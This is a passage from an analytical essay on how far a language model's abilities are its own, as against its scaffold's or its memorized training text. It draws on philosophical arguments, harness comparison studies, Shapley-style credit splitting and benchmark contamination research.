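3. The questioner types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and prints its fourth sentence.
4. This continues until the hour is up.

The machine would hold a sensible conversation about anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, for example, one of the programmers thought of it.

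He argues that we can learn nothing about a system's own intelligence from a performance that merely echoes someone else's. In his example, Jones uses a trick from a comic book to play two chess grandmasters at once and seem like a genius. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other.

Block holds that if engineers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a person's intelligence is her own even if her parents did a great deal to produce it. His argument therefore doesn't credit every machine's intelligence to its designers, and it counts against a language model only to the extent that the model plays back stored text.

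A trained network can't be Block's table, because it is far too small. Block discusses an estimate that allows 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, while the larger Olmo 3 has about 3 × 10¹⁰ weights. (Block only needed his machine to be logically possible.)

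A network can also respond to input that nobody has listed, for which a table would return nothing. Shalizi explains that a language model smooths, which means that it treats different contexts as similar and pools what followed them. Suppose "mouse" follows "the cat chased the" 75% of the time in the corpus and "the dog chased the" 25% of the time, and the corpus never mentions a ferret chasing anything. A model that treats ferrets as 80% like cats and 20% like dogs would give "mouse" a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%, after "the ferret chased the".

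Shalizi attributes most of what a model does to smoothing and treats any appearance of reasoning in the output as a by-product. But training can also produce more general methods, like the one Anthropic's team found for predicting line breaks. Block himself imagined a hybrid machine with a modest store of conversations and a set of tricks. A real model may well depend on stored text for some tasks and on general methods for others, so Block's argument has to be applied to each ability separately.

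Block's question is also about intelligence, meaning something like thought or reason. He doesn't deny that his machine has the capacity to reply sensibly. He contrasts it with a two-way radio, which lacks that capacity because a person at the other end hears each question and thinks up the answer. His programmers finished their work before the conversation began. So even though people wrote every word of the output in advance, the ability to hold the conversation belongs to the machine. The programmers' work explains why it has that ability, and they deserve the credit for the pun.

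### Skill that money can buy

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because it depends so heavily on prior knowledge and experience. With unlimited training data, a developer can give a system as much skill as she likes, which "masks a system's own generalization power", according to ARC Prize, which runs benchmarks based on his ideas. Chollet made a similar point about early AI programs, in which engineers wrote all the rules by hand. As The Next Web (2020) summarized it, those programs displayed the intelligence of their creators, which is close to what Block says about his machine.

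Chollet proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, quotes the four things he thinks a measure must take into account: the range of tasks, how hard it is to generalize to them, what was built into the system beforehand, and how much experience it has had. If one person reaches a certain level at chess after fifty games and another after fifty thousand, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently.

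Language models look bad by this standard. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without sleeping would need about 35,000 years to read the 5.5 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main training run. The comparison is a little unfair because people are born with a good deal built in, and Chollet's measure is supposed to correct for that.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) welcomes his approach partly because tests of skill favor large companies with the most data. The 2024 dialogue accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence, but questions whether everything people mean by the word reduces to it. The ARC benchmarks consist of abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the practical worry that they may measure a talent for that kind of puzzle rather than intelligence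 in general.

Skill gained through extensive practice is still real. A surgeon who needed twice as long as her colleagues to learn how to remove a gallbladder can still remove one, and her patients have little reason to care how long she took unless something unexpected happens during the operation. Chollet's argument matters most when something unexpected does happen. If we know only that a system is skilled at familiar tasks after an enormous amount of practice, we can't say much about how it will cope with an unfamiliar one.

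It also matters whether the learner is taken to be the training process or the finished model. Training needs trillions of tokens, but a finished model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Chollet's test for language models applies to the finished model. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would change his mind about them if he saw enough cases of a model adapting "on the fly" to tasks that were truly new relative to its training data. In a 2025 remark quoted on Willison's weblog, he said that failing the first ARC benchmark shows a "near-total inability" to solve problems in unfamiliar situations. A model that adapted well to such problems would show some intelligence by his standard, however much text it had been trained on.

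### Where a model's words get their meaning

If a language model only transmits what people have written, its words should get their meaning from that human text. Yet models constantly produce sentences that nobody has written before. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine whether the cultural-technology view, which they call bibliotechnism, can explain how these new sentences get their meaning.

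When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", she refers to the poet. Lederman and Mahowald say that her word has basic meaning, which by their definition only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The same word in a printed copy of her book has derivative meaning, because it is causally connected to what she wrote. Even if a page falls out of the book into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, the copies still refer to Shakespeare.

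Lederman and Mahowald next consider n-gram models, which are very simple language models that choose each word based on the n − 1 words before it. If n is 1,000, the model copies long passages from its corpus, so its output is meaningful in the same way as a photocopy.

If n is 1, the model picks each word at random and ignores the context. Each word is still a copy and has derivative meaning, but the whole string is nearly always gibberish. Even if the model happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald judge that this wouldn't be a meaningful sentence, because the arrangement of the words would be an accident, as if the wind had blown a sand dune into the shape of writing.

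A model with n = 2 is harder to classify. It might produce "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote", but the only link between "Shakespeare" and "plays" is the word between them. The paper concludes that longer sentences from such a model are probably not meaningful.

To show how a new sentence can have derivative meaning, they imagine a program that replaces the name in a human sentence with another name from the corpus. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and possibly new, but meaningful. Both the words and the structure of the sentence come from human text. In their terms, the program is causally sensitive to the structure of its input. A rough test is whether the output would reliably have a certain feature if the human text had it, and reliably lack it if the text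 didn't.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the relevant feature for language models is intelligibility. Grammar alone isn't enough, because a sentence like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but means nothing. Modern models overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and they would almost certainly produce gibberish if developers trained them on gibberish. Their new sentences can therefore inherit both their words and their coherence from the corpus. This is possible even though the models only process tokens, just as a photocopier reliably reproduces a page of words even though it only responds to ink.

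This defense of the library comparison runs into difficulty when a model makes up a name. Lederman and Mahowald had GPT-4 pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody in the corpus had used it for him, so the name can't have inherited that reference from earlier uses.

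In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts, and then describes the picture using those names, so even the things the names refer to are new. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this, based on earlier research, but they say that establishing how reliably models do it would take much more work.

The new names might still get their meaning from people in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

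- **The people who rate outputs in post-training.** But base models also seem to produce meaningful text, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that they could do the naming task well enough.
- **The developers.** A thermometer can indicate a temperature that no one has ever thought about, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But suppose one team builds a model to measure the probability of sentences and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second produced meaningful text.
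- **The person who writes the prompt.** But a program that generates random prompts might happen to produce the one about a historical person, and the answer would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option. But a reader can understand letters in the sand equally well whether a person or the wind made them, so the theory needs some other way to distinguish the two.

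They think it is simpler to suppose that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism is the philosophical theory that something has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behavior well. For example, we can predict that someone will buy coffee far more easily from her desire for it than from the state of her cells, but attributing desires to a falling apple adds nothing to an explanation based on gravity. They argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should therefore count the invented names as some evidence that language models have such states. They don't claim to have settled the matter, and they point out that rabbits and spiders have beliefs too.

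Lederman and Mahowald's replies to the four proposals depend on intuitions about unusual cases, and someone with different intuitions could keep the library comparison. She could also point out that people often give new names to things in human text, as in "call this point P" in a geometry book. A model might be causally sensitive to that practice even when the name is new. Lederman and Mahowald's general answer to such repairs is that we should replace a theory that has to keep getting more complicated with a simpler one.

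### Why meaning and ability come apart

Even if the defenders of the library comparison are right that every meaningful word in a model's output gets its meaning from people, we can't conclude from this what the model can do. A photocopier can produce a meaningful page about gallbladder surgery. Lederman and Mahowald themselves use the photocopier to show that a system needs neither understanding nor knowledge of the world to produce meaningful text. Meaningful text can also be false, so someone who wants to use a model to find software flaws needs to know how often its reports are right.

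An ability doesn't require basic meaning. The numerals on a pocket calculator stand for numbers only because people use them that way, but the calculator can still multiply. Similarly, the word "kernel" in the OpenBSD bug report got its meaning from generations of programmers, but the code determined whether the invalid packets crashed the kernel.

Lederman and Mahowald investigate where a model's words get their meaning by imagining changes to the training text. Harding and Sharadin test whether a model is trying to add by changing the sum it is given, while leaving the trained model alone. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model has learned to add and continues "24 + 34 =" with 58. If its corpus had contained only sums in base eight, which uses only the digits 0 to 7, it would have learned to continue the same prompt with 60. The corpus therefore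 explains which kind of arithmetic the model does. But after training, changing the 24 to 25 changes the answer without changing the weights, even if the corpus doesn't contain the new sum.

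## The view that abilities belong to the model and its software together

A trained model can't do anything until another program gives it input and uses its output. Supporters of the system view therefore think that people who ask what "the model" can do are asking about the wrong thing. In the OpenBSD search, the model was one part of a larger system that opened the files, ran the tests and produced the bug report. Part of the argument for this view is about which words apply to the model and which apply to the whole system. The rest comes from experiments in which researchers keep the same model and change the software around it.

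### A question about Rwanda

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, notes that people use the term "large language model" both for a mathematical function, which he calls the bare-bones model, and for products that contain one, such as ChatGPT. Someone who prompts the bare-bones model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is, in an important sense, asking which words are likely to come next in human text, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer. "The Shire" is an equally good answer to a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. The model does the same thing both times, although the first answer is about the real world and the second is about a novel.

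In Shanahan's main example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and then asks a simple chatbot called BOT. Both answer Burundi, and Alice might remark that both knew. A question followed immediately by its bare answer isn't very common in human text, but dialogue with named speakers is common in plays and film scripts, so BOT's software puts a hidden passage before Alice's question. The passage introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI, gives two sample exchanges, and leaves the AI's next line blank for the model to fill in. The software also keeps track of whose turn it is, so even a system this simple consists of a model and a scaffold.

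Shanahan considers the model and the whole system separately. He thinks it is a category mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The bare model contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does, and it can't check a sentence against anything outside itself. Asking whether the whole system has beliefs does at least make sense, but he thinks BOT has none, because it can't investigate the world or change its mind based on what it finds.

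In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says he was asking when it is appropriate to use a word such as "belief", not claiming, as some readers thought, that chatbots are "just" next-token predictors and could never have beliefs. People first used "belief" for creatures that act, find things out and adjust, so he ranks systems by how close they come to this. The bare model ranks lowest, followed by simple chatbots, then systems that can take in images, fetch web pages or run code, and finally robots. The higher a system ranks, the less caution he thinks we need in talking about its beliefs.

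Belief isn't the same as ability, and someone who accepts all of this could still hold that the bare model has abilities of its own. Shanahan treats reasoning differently from knowledge. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, we can conclude that Gilfred is splonky without looking at the world. He questions whether we can trust a model's reasoning, because a model that imitates good arguments may make a mistake at any point, while each step of a theorem prover's program follows a rule of logic. One remedy he suggests is to put the model inside an algorithm that enforces the logical steps.

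A capability has to be reliable, and a scaffold can supply some of that reliability. Finding a software flaw involves both of the things Shanahan discusses, reasoning and facts about the world. Reading code to work out what it would do with an unusual packet is mostly reasoning, but the scaffold has to run a test to find out whether the packet crashes the kernel.

### Where the model stops

Harding and Sharadin, who defend the model view, propose a "fixed point" rule for deciding what counts as part of the model. If evaluators hold a feature of the scaffold fixed across all their evaluations of a model, it makes sense to count that feature as part of the model. Evaluators constantly vary their prompts, so prompts usually don't count. But if a company offers its model only with a particular hidden prompt and content filter, outsiders always test all three together, so under the rule the prompt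 and filter are part of the model. Harding and Sharadin add that an especially complex scaffold, such as one that chains many model calls together, is better seen as a change to the architecture that creates a new model.

These two ideas can conflict, since a complex scaffold may change every week while a one-sentence prompt may never change. The rule also makes the boundary depend on who is testing, because the company's own staff can switch off the filter and would draw the boundary elsewhere. If the company then published the weights, the boundary would move even though the weights had not changed.

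That isn't a serious problem if the boundary is only a bookkeeping convention, as Harding and Sharadin roughly see it. But then "the model can do it in a good scaffold" and "the model and scaffold can do it together" may be two descriptions of the same facts. Some benchmark builders already avoid choosing between them. Terminal-Bench's page on *Harbor-Index*, a collection of hard tasks for AI agents, describes a first filter that combined three models with two harnesses each and gave each of the six pairs three attempts at every task. The filter kept a task if at most 6 of the 18 attempts succeeded.

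Convention can't settle how much the results change when someone swaps one part and keeps the others. Two much-discussed kinds of measurement seem to support opposite answers to that question.

### One and a half percent, or a factor of four

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on scientific tasks in eight areas, including simulating molecules, planning chemical syntheses and identifying unknown ions in a solution. The agents used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each in two scaffolds.

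First, the researchers estimated each model's abilities in each area from its answers to separate questions on the knowledge and reasoning that the area requires. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts success on the main tasks from those abilities, the type and breadth of the task, the scaffold, and how fully the tools were described. Reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the variance that this statistical model explains, the task and its breadth for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

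In a further experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues started new runs partway through by replaying steps from earlier ones. When the task was to build a program that predicts the properties of materials, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate above normal. When the task was to identify a molecule or an ion, success improved only if the agent received nearly the whole of a successful run. They conclude that better scaffolds alone won't fix the way these agents reason. In 68% of the runs they annotated, for example, the agent gathered a piece of evidence and then ignored it. (They took that figure from only one of the two scaffolds, because the other didn't record the reasoning explicitly.)

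The opposite answer comes from work on AgentFlow, a program that repeatedly runs a harness, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the harness. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), the paper that introduced AgentFlow, states that changing only the harness can change success rates "several-fold". In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) report that pass rates for one fixed model ranged from about 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses on a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks.

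That range probably depends on including some poor harnesses. Wizwand's leaderboard *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17* lists ten harnesses that scored between 65.6% and 84.3% with Claude Opus 4.6. AgentFlow scored highest, but it began at 35.2%, according to a summary of *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*. Repairs to the tool connections and the coordination between agents added 28.8 points, specialist agents and retries added 15.8, and running several agents in parallel and merging their work added the last 4.5.

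The two results are compatible, partly because the researchers mean different things by a scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues count tools as part of the environment and gave every agent the same ones. In AgentFlow, the tool connections belong to the harness, and they were part of the repairs that produced the biggest gain. The two scaffolds in the first study also differ very little. In one, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text, and in the other it makes the calls in a structured format.

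The other reason is mathematical. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a factor's share of it depends on how different the tested versions of that factor are. Suppose two models differ by 40 points on average, two scaffolds differ by d points, and the effects simply add up. Each model is then 20 points from the mean and each scaffold d/2 points, so

scaffold's share of the variance = (d/2)² / (20² + (d/2)²)

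If the scaffolds differ by 5 points, their share of the variance is 6.25/406.25, or about 1.5%. Replacing them with two that differ by 40 points raises the share to 50%, although the models haven't changed. Because the differences are squared, small effects also look even smaller than they are. A 5-point difference is an eighth of a 40-point one but contributes only a sixty-fourth as much variance. A study that tests a single model will attribute none of the variance to the model, however good it is.

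A part of a system can also be necessary even if it explains only a small share of the differences in results. All the agents in the study had a scaffold that passed on their tool calls, and without one they couldn't have measured or simulated anything. Similarly, if all the surgeons in a comparison work in well-equipped operating theatres, the theatres will explain almost none of the difference in their results, but the surgeons still couldn't operate without them.

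### Seven harnesses and ten models

Real data from a larger comparison show how much the choice of scaffolds matters. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran all 70 combinations of seven harnesses and ten models once on 274 office and programming tasks. They publish the average score for each combination, from which one can calculate how much of the variance is associated with the model, how much with the harness, and how much is left over for particular pairings.

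| Harnesses included | Model | Harness | Particular pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| All except Goose and Nanobot, the two with the lowest averages | 80% | 2% | 18% |

Leaving out two harnesses is enough to turn a result that looks moderately friendly to the system view into one that looks much like the result of Ríos-García and colleagues. (The last column includes some random variation, because each combination attempted each task only once.)

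To measure how well a pairing works, Yao and colleagues compare its score with the score one would expect if the effects of model and harness simply added up:

expected score = model's average + harness's average − overall average

Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two smaller models that Yao and colleagues ran on their own computers, averages 52.8 across the harnesses. The Goose harness averages 62.5 across the models, and the overall average is 65.0. From these averages, one would expect Qwen to score about 50 in Goose, but it scored 25.9 there and 65.1 in a harness called OpenCode. Yao and colleagues trace the failures partly to the model's choice of tools. Goose was the best of the seven harnesses for two of the other models, so it isn't a bad harness in general.

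Qwen is an extreme case. For each of the other nine models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points. Models with higher average scores also tended to vary less between harnesses, although the correlation doesn't establish the cause. No harness was best for all ten models on the general tasks. The gaps were often larger on a separate set of 26 tasks involving images and other media. Kimi-K3, for example, scored 28.1 in one harness and 72.7 in another.

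The harness also affects how well a model finds software flaws. *ChainAgent* (2026) describes a harness built to find web application flaws that attackers could combine. DeepSeek-v4-Flash found 136 real flaws in this harness and 58 in Codex, a general-purpose coding harness. With a different model, the gap was smaller. Readers can therefore learn little from a good DeepSeek score on this task unless they also know which harness was used.

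### A small model and nine planted flaws

Developers can build a system in which the model does almost nothing. Riegler and colleagues wrote a C program of about 550 lines, planted nine flaws of different kinds in it, and added harmless code designed to fool simple scanners. They then searched the program with copies of a model with 1.2 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of the larger Olmo 3.

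The full system gave the copies different roles and combined them with conventional tools. One component searched the source code for suspicious patterns. Another fed the program handwritten inputs and model-generated variations of them, while a tool called AddressSanitizer checked for memory errors. The system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop.

Riegler and colleagues then switched off the handcrafted parts: the pattern search, the handwritten inputs, and a final step that tidied up the labels. They counted a flaw as found only if the model pointed to the right line or produced an input that made the program crash. The model pointed to the right line for two of the nine flaws, and named the type of flaw correctly for only one of these. None of its inputs made the program crash. Many were unusable because they contained placeholder text or commands that broke off halfway.

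The difference between nine and zero shows that the handcrafted parts were necessary, but not whether the model was. Testing that would require keeping the handcrafted parts and removing the model. A breakdown of the nine flaws suggests that little would change, because another part of the system also found the one flaw credited to the model's own reading of the code. Riegler and colleagues conclude that a capability is a property of the model, the scaffold and the test procedure together, and they apply this to the US export controls that briefly took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. On their own target, though, the ability seems to have belonged almost entirely to the scaffold.

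Someone with a careless version of the model view could treat the scaffold as just a background condition and argue that the small model can find all nine flaws, because runs that include it reliably do so under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin can reject this argument because they require the model's own output to be aimed at the task and to succeed at it. But an evaluator who sees only "9 of 9" can't tell whether the model's output met that requirement.

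Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that they revised the scaffold through five versions while testing it on the same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other programs. One early version got a perfect score by reading the names of the flaws from comments in the source code. They also used only one size of model, so they don't claim that scaffolds generally matter more than models.

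Their early mistake shows that a scaffold can hold the answers to a test just as a model can. *MetaVul* (2026) describes another program that designs harnesses automatically. To avoid the same mistake, it searches for good harnesses on one set of code samples and tests them on a second set that the design program never sees. Otherwise, the paper notes, nobody could distinguish an improvement from memorization. AgentFlow passed a harder test of this kind when it used Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights, to find ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Nobody could have tuned the harness to those flaws in advance, but the result doesn't show how many the same model would have found with a different harness.

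### Dividing a gain of 70 points

When the right pairing matters this much, it is hard to say how much each part contributed. Suppose a team tests a weak and a strong model, each with both a plain and a rich scaffold, and gets the following success rates (the numbers are invented).

| | Plain scaffold | Rich scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 15% |
| Strong model | 20% | 80% |

Perhaps the rich scaffold includes a debugger that only the strong model can use properly. The team switches from the weak model in the plain scaffold to the strong model in the rich one, and the success rate rises by 70 points. How many of those points are due to the model?

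If the team changes the model first, the rate rises from 10% to 20%, and changing the scaffold then raises it to 80%. The model accounts for 10 points of the gain and the scaffold for 60. If the team changes the scaffold first, the rate rises from 10% to 15%, and changing the model then raises it to 80%. The model then accounts for 65 points and the scaffold for 5. Both calculations are correct, and both orders produce the same system.

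A common compromise comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. One lists every order in which the members could join, notes what each adds when it joins, and takes the average. Here there are only two orders:

model's share = (10 + 65)/2 = 37.5 points

scaffold's share = (60 + 5)/2 = 32.5 points

The shares add up to 70, as they should, and neither part gains from being counted first or last. By itself, the better model adds 10 points and the better scaffold adds 5. The remaining 55 points appear only when the team has both, and Shapley's method gives half of them to each. That division is fair, but no experiment could show that 27.5 of those points came from the model.

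The answer also depends on the starting point. Suppose the team compares its final system with the weak model without a scaffold, and that neither model can do any of the tasks without one. The total gain is then 80 points. Changing the model first adds nothing, and changing it last adds 65 points, so the model's average share is 32.5 points and the scaffold's is 47.5. The model's share of the credit falls from a little over half to about two-fifths because the team chose a different starting point.

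In this example the stronger model benefits far more from the rich scaffold, but in Yao and colleagues' data, weaker models usually depended more on their harness. An evaluator can't assume either pattern and has to test the combinations of model and software.

### When a share means something

The clearest results come from changing one part and asking a narrow question about it. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested whether a written plan helps a model with customer-service tasks such as changing an order or handling a return. A plan also makes the prompt longer, which might itself have an effect, so they compared real plans with shuffled words from the shop's policy, matched to each plan in length and layout.

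With the real plans, the success rate was 7.2 points higher across 265 matched comparisons. The 90% interval runs from 1.2 to 13.4 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is quite uncertain. This figure is a meaningful measure of the scaffold's contribution because it is clear exactly what changed and what stayed the same. But it is an average over models. Two gained the most, and a third, Kimi, gained almost nothing despite starting from a similar success rate.

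Zhang and colleagues also tested a checker that looks at the end of a conversation and can reject the result. It rejected 61% of wrong results and 17% of correct ones. The checker can't raise the success rate, because it runs after the work is over, but it makes accepted results more trustworthy. Its value therefore depends on how much harm a wrong result would do, which a single share of "performance" would not show.

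The checker is the same model with a different prompt. The scaffold determines that a check takes place and what the checker sees, but the ability to spot a mistake comes from the weights. The same is true of the last run in the OpenBSD search, in which the model checked whether the reported flaw was real. If an evaluator credits the whole effect of such a step to the scaffold, some of the model's ability is wrongly attributed to the scaffold.

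Separate shares for the model and the scaffold are useful when the evaluator names the alternatives and the effects roughly add up. If the strong model in the rich scaffold had scored 25% in the invented example, the better model would have added 10 points and the better scaffold 5, whichever was upgraded first, and it would make sense to report those numbers. When the effects don't add up, an evaluator can still answer specific practical questions without averaging. For example, a team that already owns the rich scaffold should expect to gain 65 points by buying the stronger model.

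If nobody has such a choice in mind, it is better to report the score of each combination, along with the tools, the number of attempts and the rules of the test. The rules matter because a score is evidence of an ability only if the test can't be passed without that ability, as *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues. In the invented case, the evaluator would publish all four success rates. Readers could then see that neither the strong model nor the rich scaffold gets beyond 20% without the other, which the figures 37.5 and 32.5 don't show.

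## How far performance rests on memorized text

Even a table of every model's score in every scaffold can mislead if the training data included the test questions or their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. An evaluator usually wants to measure generalization, which is success on cases that differ from those in the training data. A contaminated test may instead measure memorization, which is success that depends on having stored a specific training text or answer.

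### What counts as memorizing

The strictest measure of memorization is verbatim extraction. A researcher gives the model the start of a text from the training corpus, say fifty tokens, and checks whether the output matches the next fifty exactly. On ordinary prose, luck can't explain a match. If the model's perplexity on similar unseen text is 4, it gives each correct token a probability of about 1/4 on average, so it would get fifty in a row right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A match proves little if the text is predictable, though, because a model can continue a list of even numbers without having stored that list.

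Exact matching also misses much memorized text. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a passage together from several training texts that partly overlap with it. Measures of near-verbatim recall therefore allow for some differences in wording. The survey also covers the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a passage divided by the length of the shortest prompt that gets the model to output it. If a ten-token prompt elicits a hundred-token passage, the ratio is 10, and most of the passage must have come from the weights. If the shortest prompt is as long as the passage, the prompt may simply contain it.

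Neither kind of recall test shows whether stored text helps a model with a task. For that, researchers compare its success on items it saw in training with its success on similar items it didn't see. Suppose a share c of a test leaked into the training data, and the model gets a proportion s of the seen items right and a proportion u of the unseen ones. Then

reported score = c × s + (1 − c) × u

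If 10% of a test's questions leaked into the training data, and the model gets 95% of those and 65% of the rest right, it scores 68%, which is 3 points too high. Outsiders rarely know which questions a model saw, so they often have to guess the leaked share, or reword the questions and hope the new versions count as unseen.

### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorization in bits. An efficient code needs 60 bits to write down a text that has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, and 20 bits if the probability is 2⁻²⁰. Put simply, they compare the trained model with a reference that reflects the general patterns of the data but nothing about the particular text:

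bits memorized = log₂(probability from the trained model ÷ probability from the reference)

If a reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻²⁰, the trained model has memorized 40 bits of the sentence.

Researchers measured how much a model can memorize by training models on random strings. These have no patterns to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by storing them. As the amount of data grew, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models. Models trained on real text memorized until they were full. After that, memorization of individual texts fell and the models began to generalize, presumably because a full model can improve only by learning patterns that many texts share.

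The figure of 3.6 isn't a constant of nature. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows the same approach with its own family of small models and arrives at about 0.8 bits per weight. It also cautions that such measurements show how much a model did store in training, which may be less than it could. For a model with 8 billion weights and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes of text per token, the larger figure gives

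storage: 8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

corpus: 15 trillion × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes

Uncompressed, the corpus is about 17,000 times what the weights can hold, but text compresses well. If a good model has a perplexity of 8 on the corpus, each token carries log₂ 8, or 3, bits of information that the model can't predict. The corpus then shrinks to 45 trillion bits, or 5.6 terabytes, which is still about 1,600 times what the weights can hold. The model has room for about one bit per 520 tokens, so it can't be a copy of its corpus, even if the capacity estimate is off by a factor of ten.

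A model could easily store a test's questions and answers, however. At the same 3 bits per token, 10,000 questions of 100 tokens each take 3 million bits, or about 0.01% of the model's capacity. The answer key alone, with four options per question, takes only 2.5 kilobytes. Models also memorize some text more than other text. Gan and colleagues cite experiments in which removing duplicates from the corpus reduced memorization, and others in which larger models memorized more. Popular test questions are the kind of text that many websites copy. The storage arithmetic is therefore a good argument against the idea that models only play back their corpus, but it can't rule out memorization as the explanation for a particular test score.

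### Test questions on the web

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They tested six models, all now old, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3.

The first step was a web search for 513 of the questions. A question counted as contaminated if the top five search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this standard, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The rate varied widely by subject, with six out of nine contaminated in philosophy, but each subject had only nine questions.

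The paper reports an average score of 74%, with 13.8% of the questions contaminated. If the models had answered every contaminated question correctly from memory, their score on the others would be (0.74 − 0.138)/(1 − 0.138), or about 70%, so contamination could have added at most about 4 points. The paper's own estimate is also 4 points, but it is the product of the score, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, not a measured effect. The real effect could be larger if the models saw questions that the search for contamination missed.

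GPT-4o then rewrote about a hundred questions in two ways, once in different words and once describing the people or things in the question without naming them. For example, "the Treaty of Versailles" might become "the treaty signed in a hall of mirrors in 1919". Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 each lost 14.6 points on the indirect version.

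Either memorization or harder questions would explain such a drop. A reader of the indirect version has to work out which treaty it means before answering. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes or a style that suits some models better than others. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, scored 8.9 points higher on them than on the originals.

The paper's most dramatic figure is that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorization. Reddy M and Karmakar hid either one of the wrong answers or the longest word in the question, and asked the model to fill in the gap. They compared the results with chance, which they put at about 0.002% for the missing word. Chance is the wrong comparison, because filling in missing words from context is very close to what base training teaches. If the visible options are "north", "south" and "east", a model can supply "west" without having memorized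 the test. A fairer control would run the same procedure on questions written after the model's training ended.

DeepSeek-R1's results make the procedure look even less reliable. The model never reproduced a hidden word or option exactly, but in 76.6% of cases its output contained at least half of the hidden option. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as a special, distributed form of memorization. It seems at least as likely that R1 produced long passages of reasoning, which would rarely match a word exactly but would often include half the words of a short option. R1 also answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, which is another reason to suspect the set-up.

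Together, the six models reproduced 14.2% of the wrong options word for word, which is probably the most informative figure. Some of those options were guessable, but others probably weren't, and knowing the subject doesn't require knowing the exact wording of a wrong answer. Still, a model can remember a question without relying on that memory to answer it. If the models had correctly answered all of the 72.5% from memory, a total score of 74% would mean they got only about 5% of the rest right, far worse than guessing.

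### Programs that stop working when the prompt changes

Coding benchmarks raise the same worry, because most of them consist of public code. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks by changing each prompt in a series of small ways that a person would ignore. They scored several answers at each step, and defined the sensitivity score as the largest drop in quality from one step to the next. They reasoned that a model reproducing a stored solution would fail abruptly once the prompt no longer matched, while a model that had learned a general method would get worse gradually, if at all.

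The model StarCoder's sensitivity reached 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems included in its training data, which suggests that the method works. Qwen2.5-Coder stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. Scores were 0.4 to 0.7 for writing program tests and below 0.3 for summarizing code.
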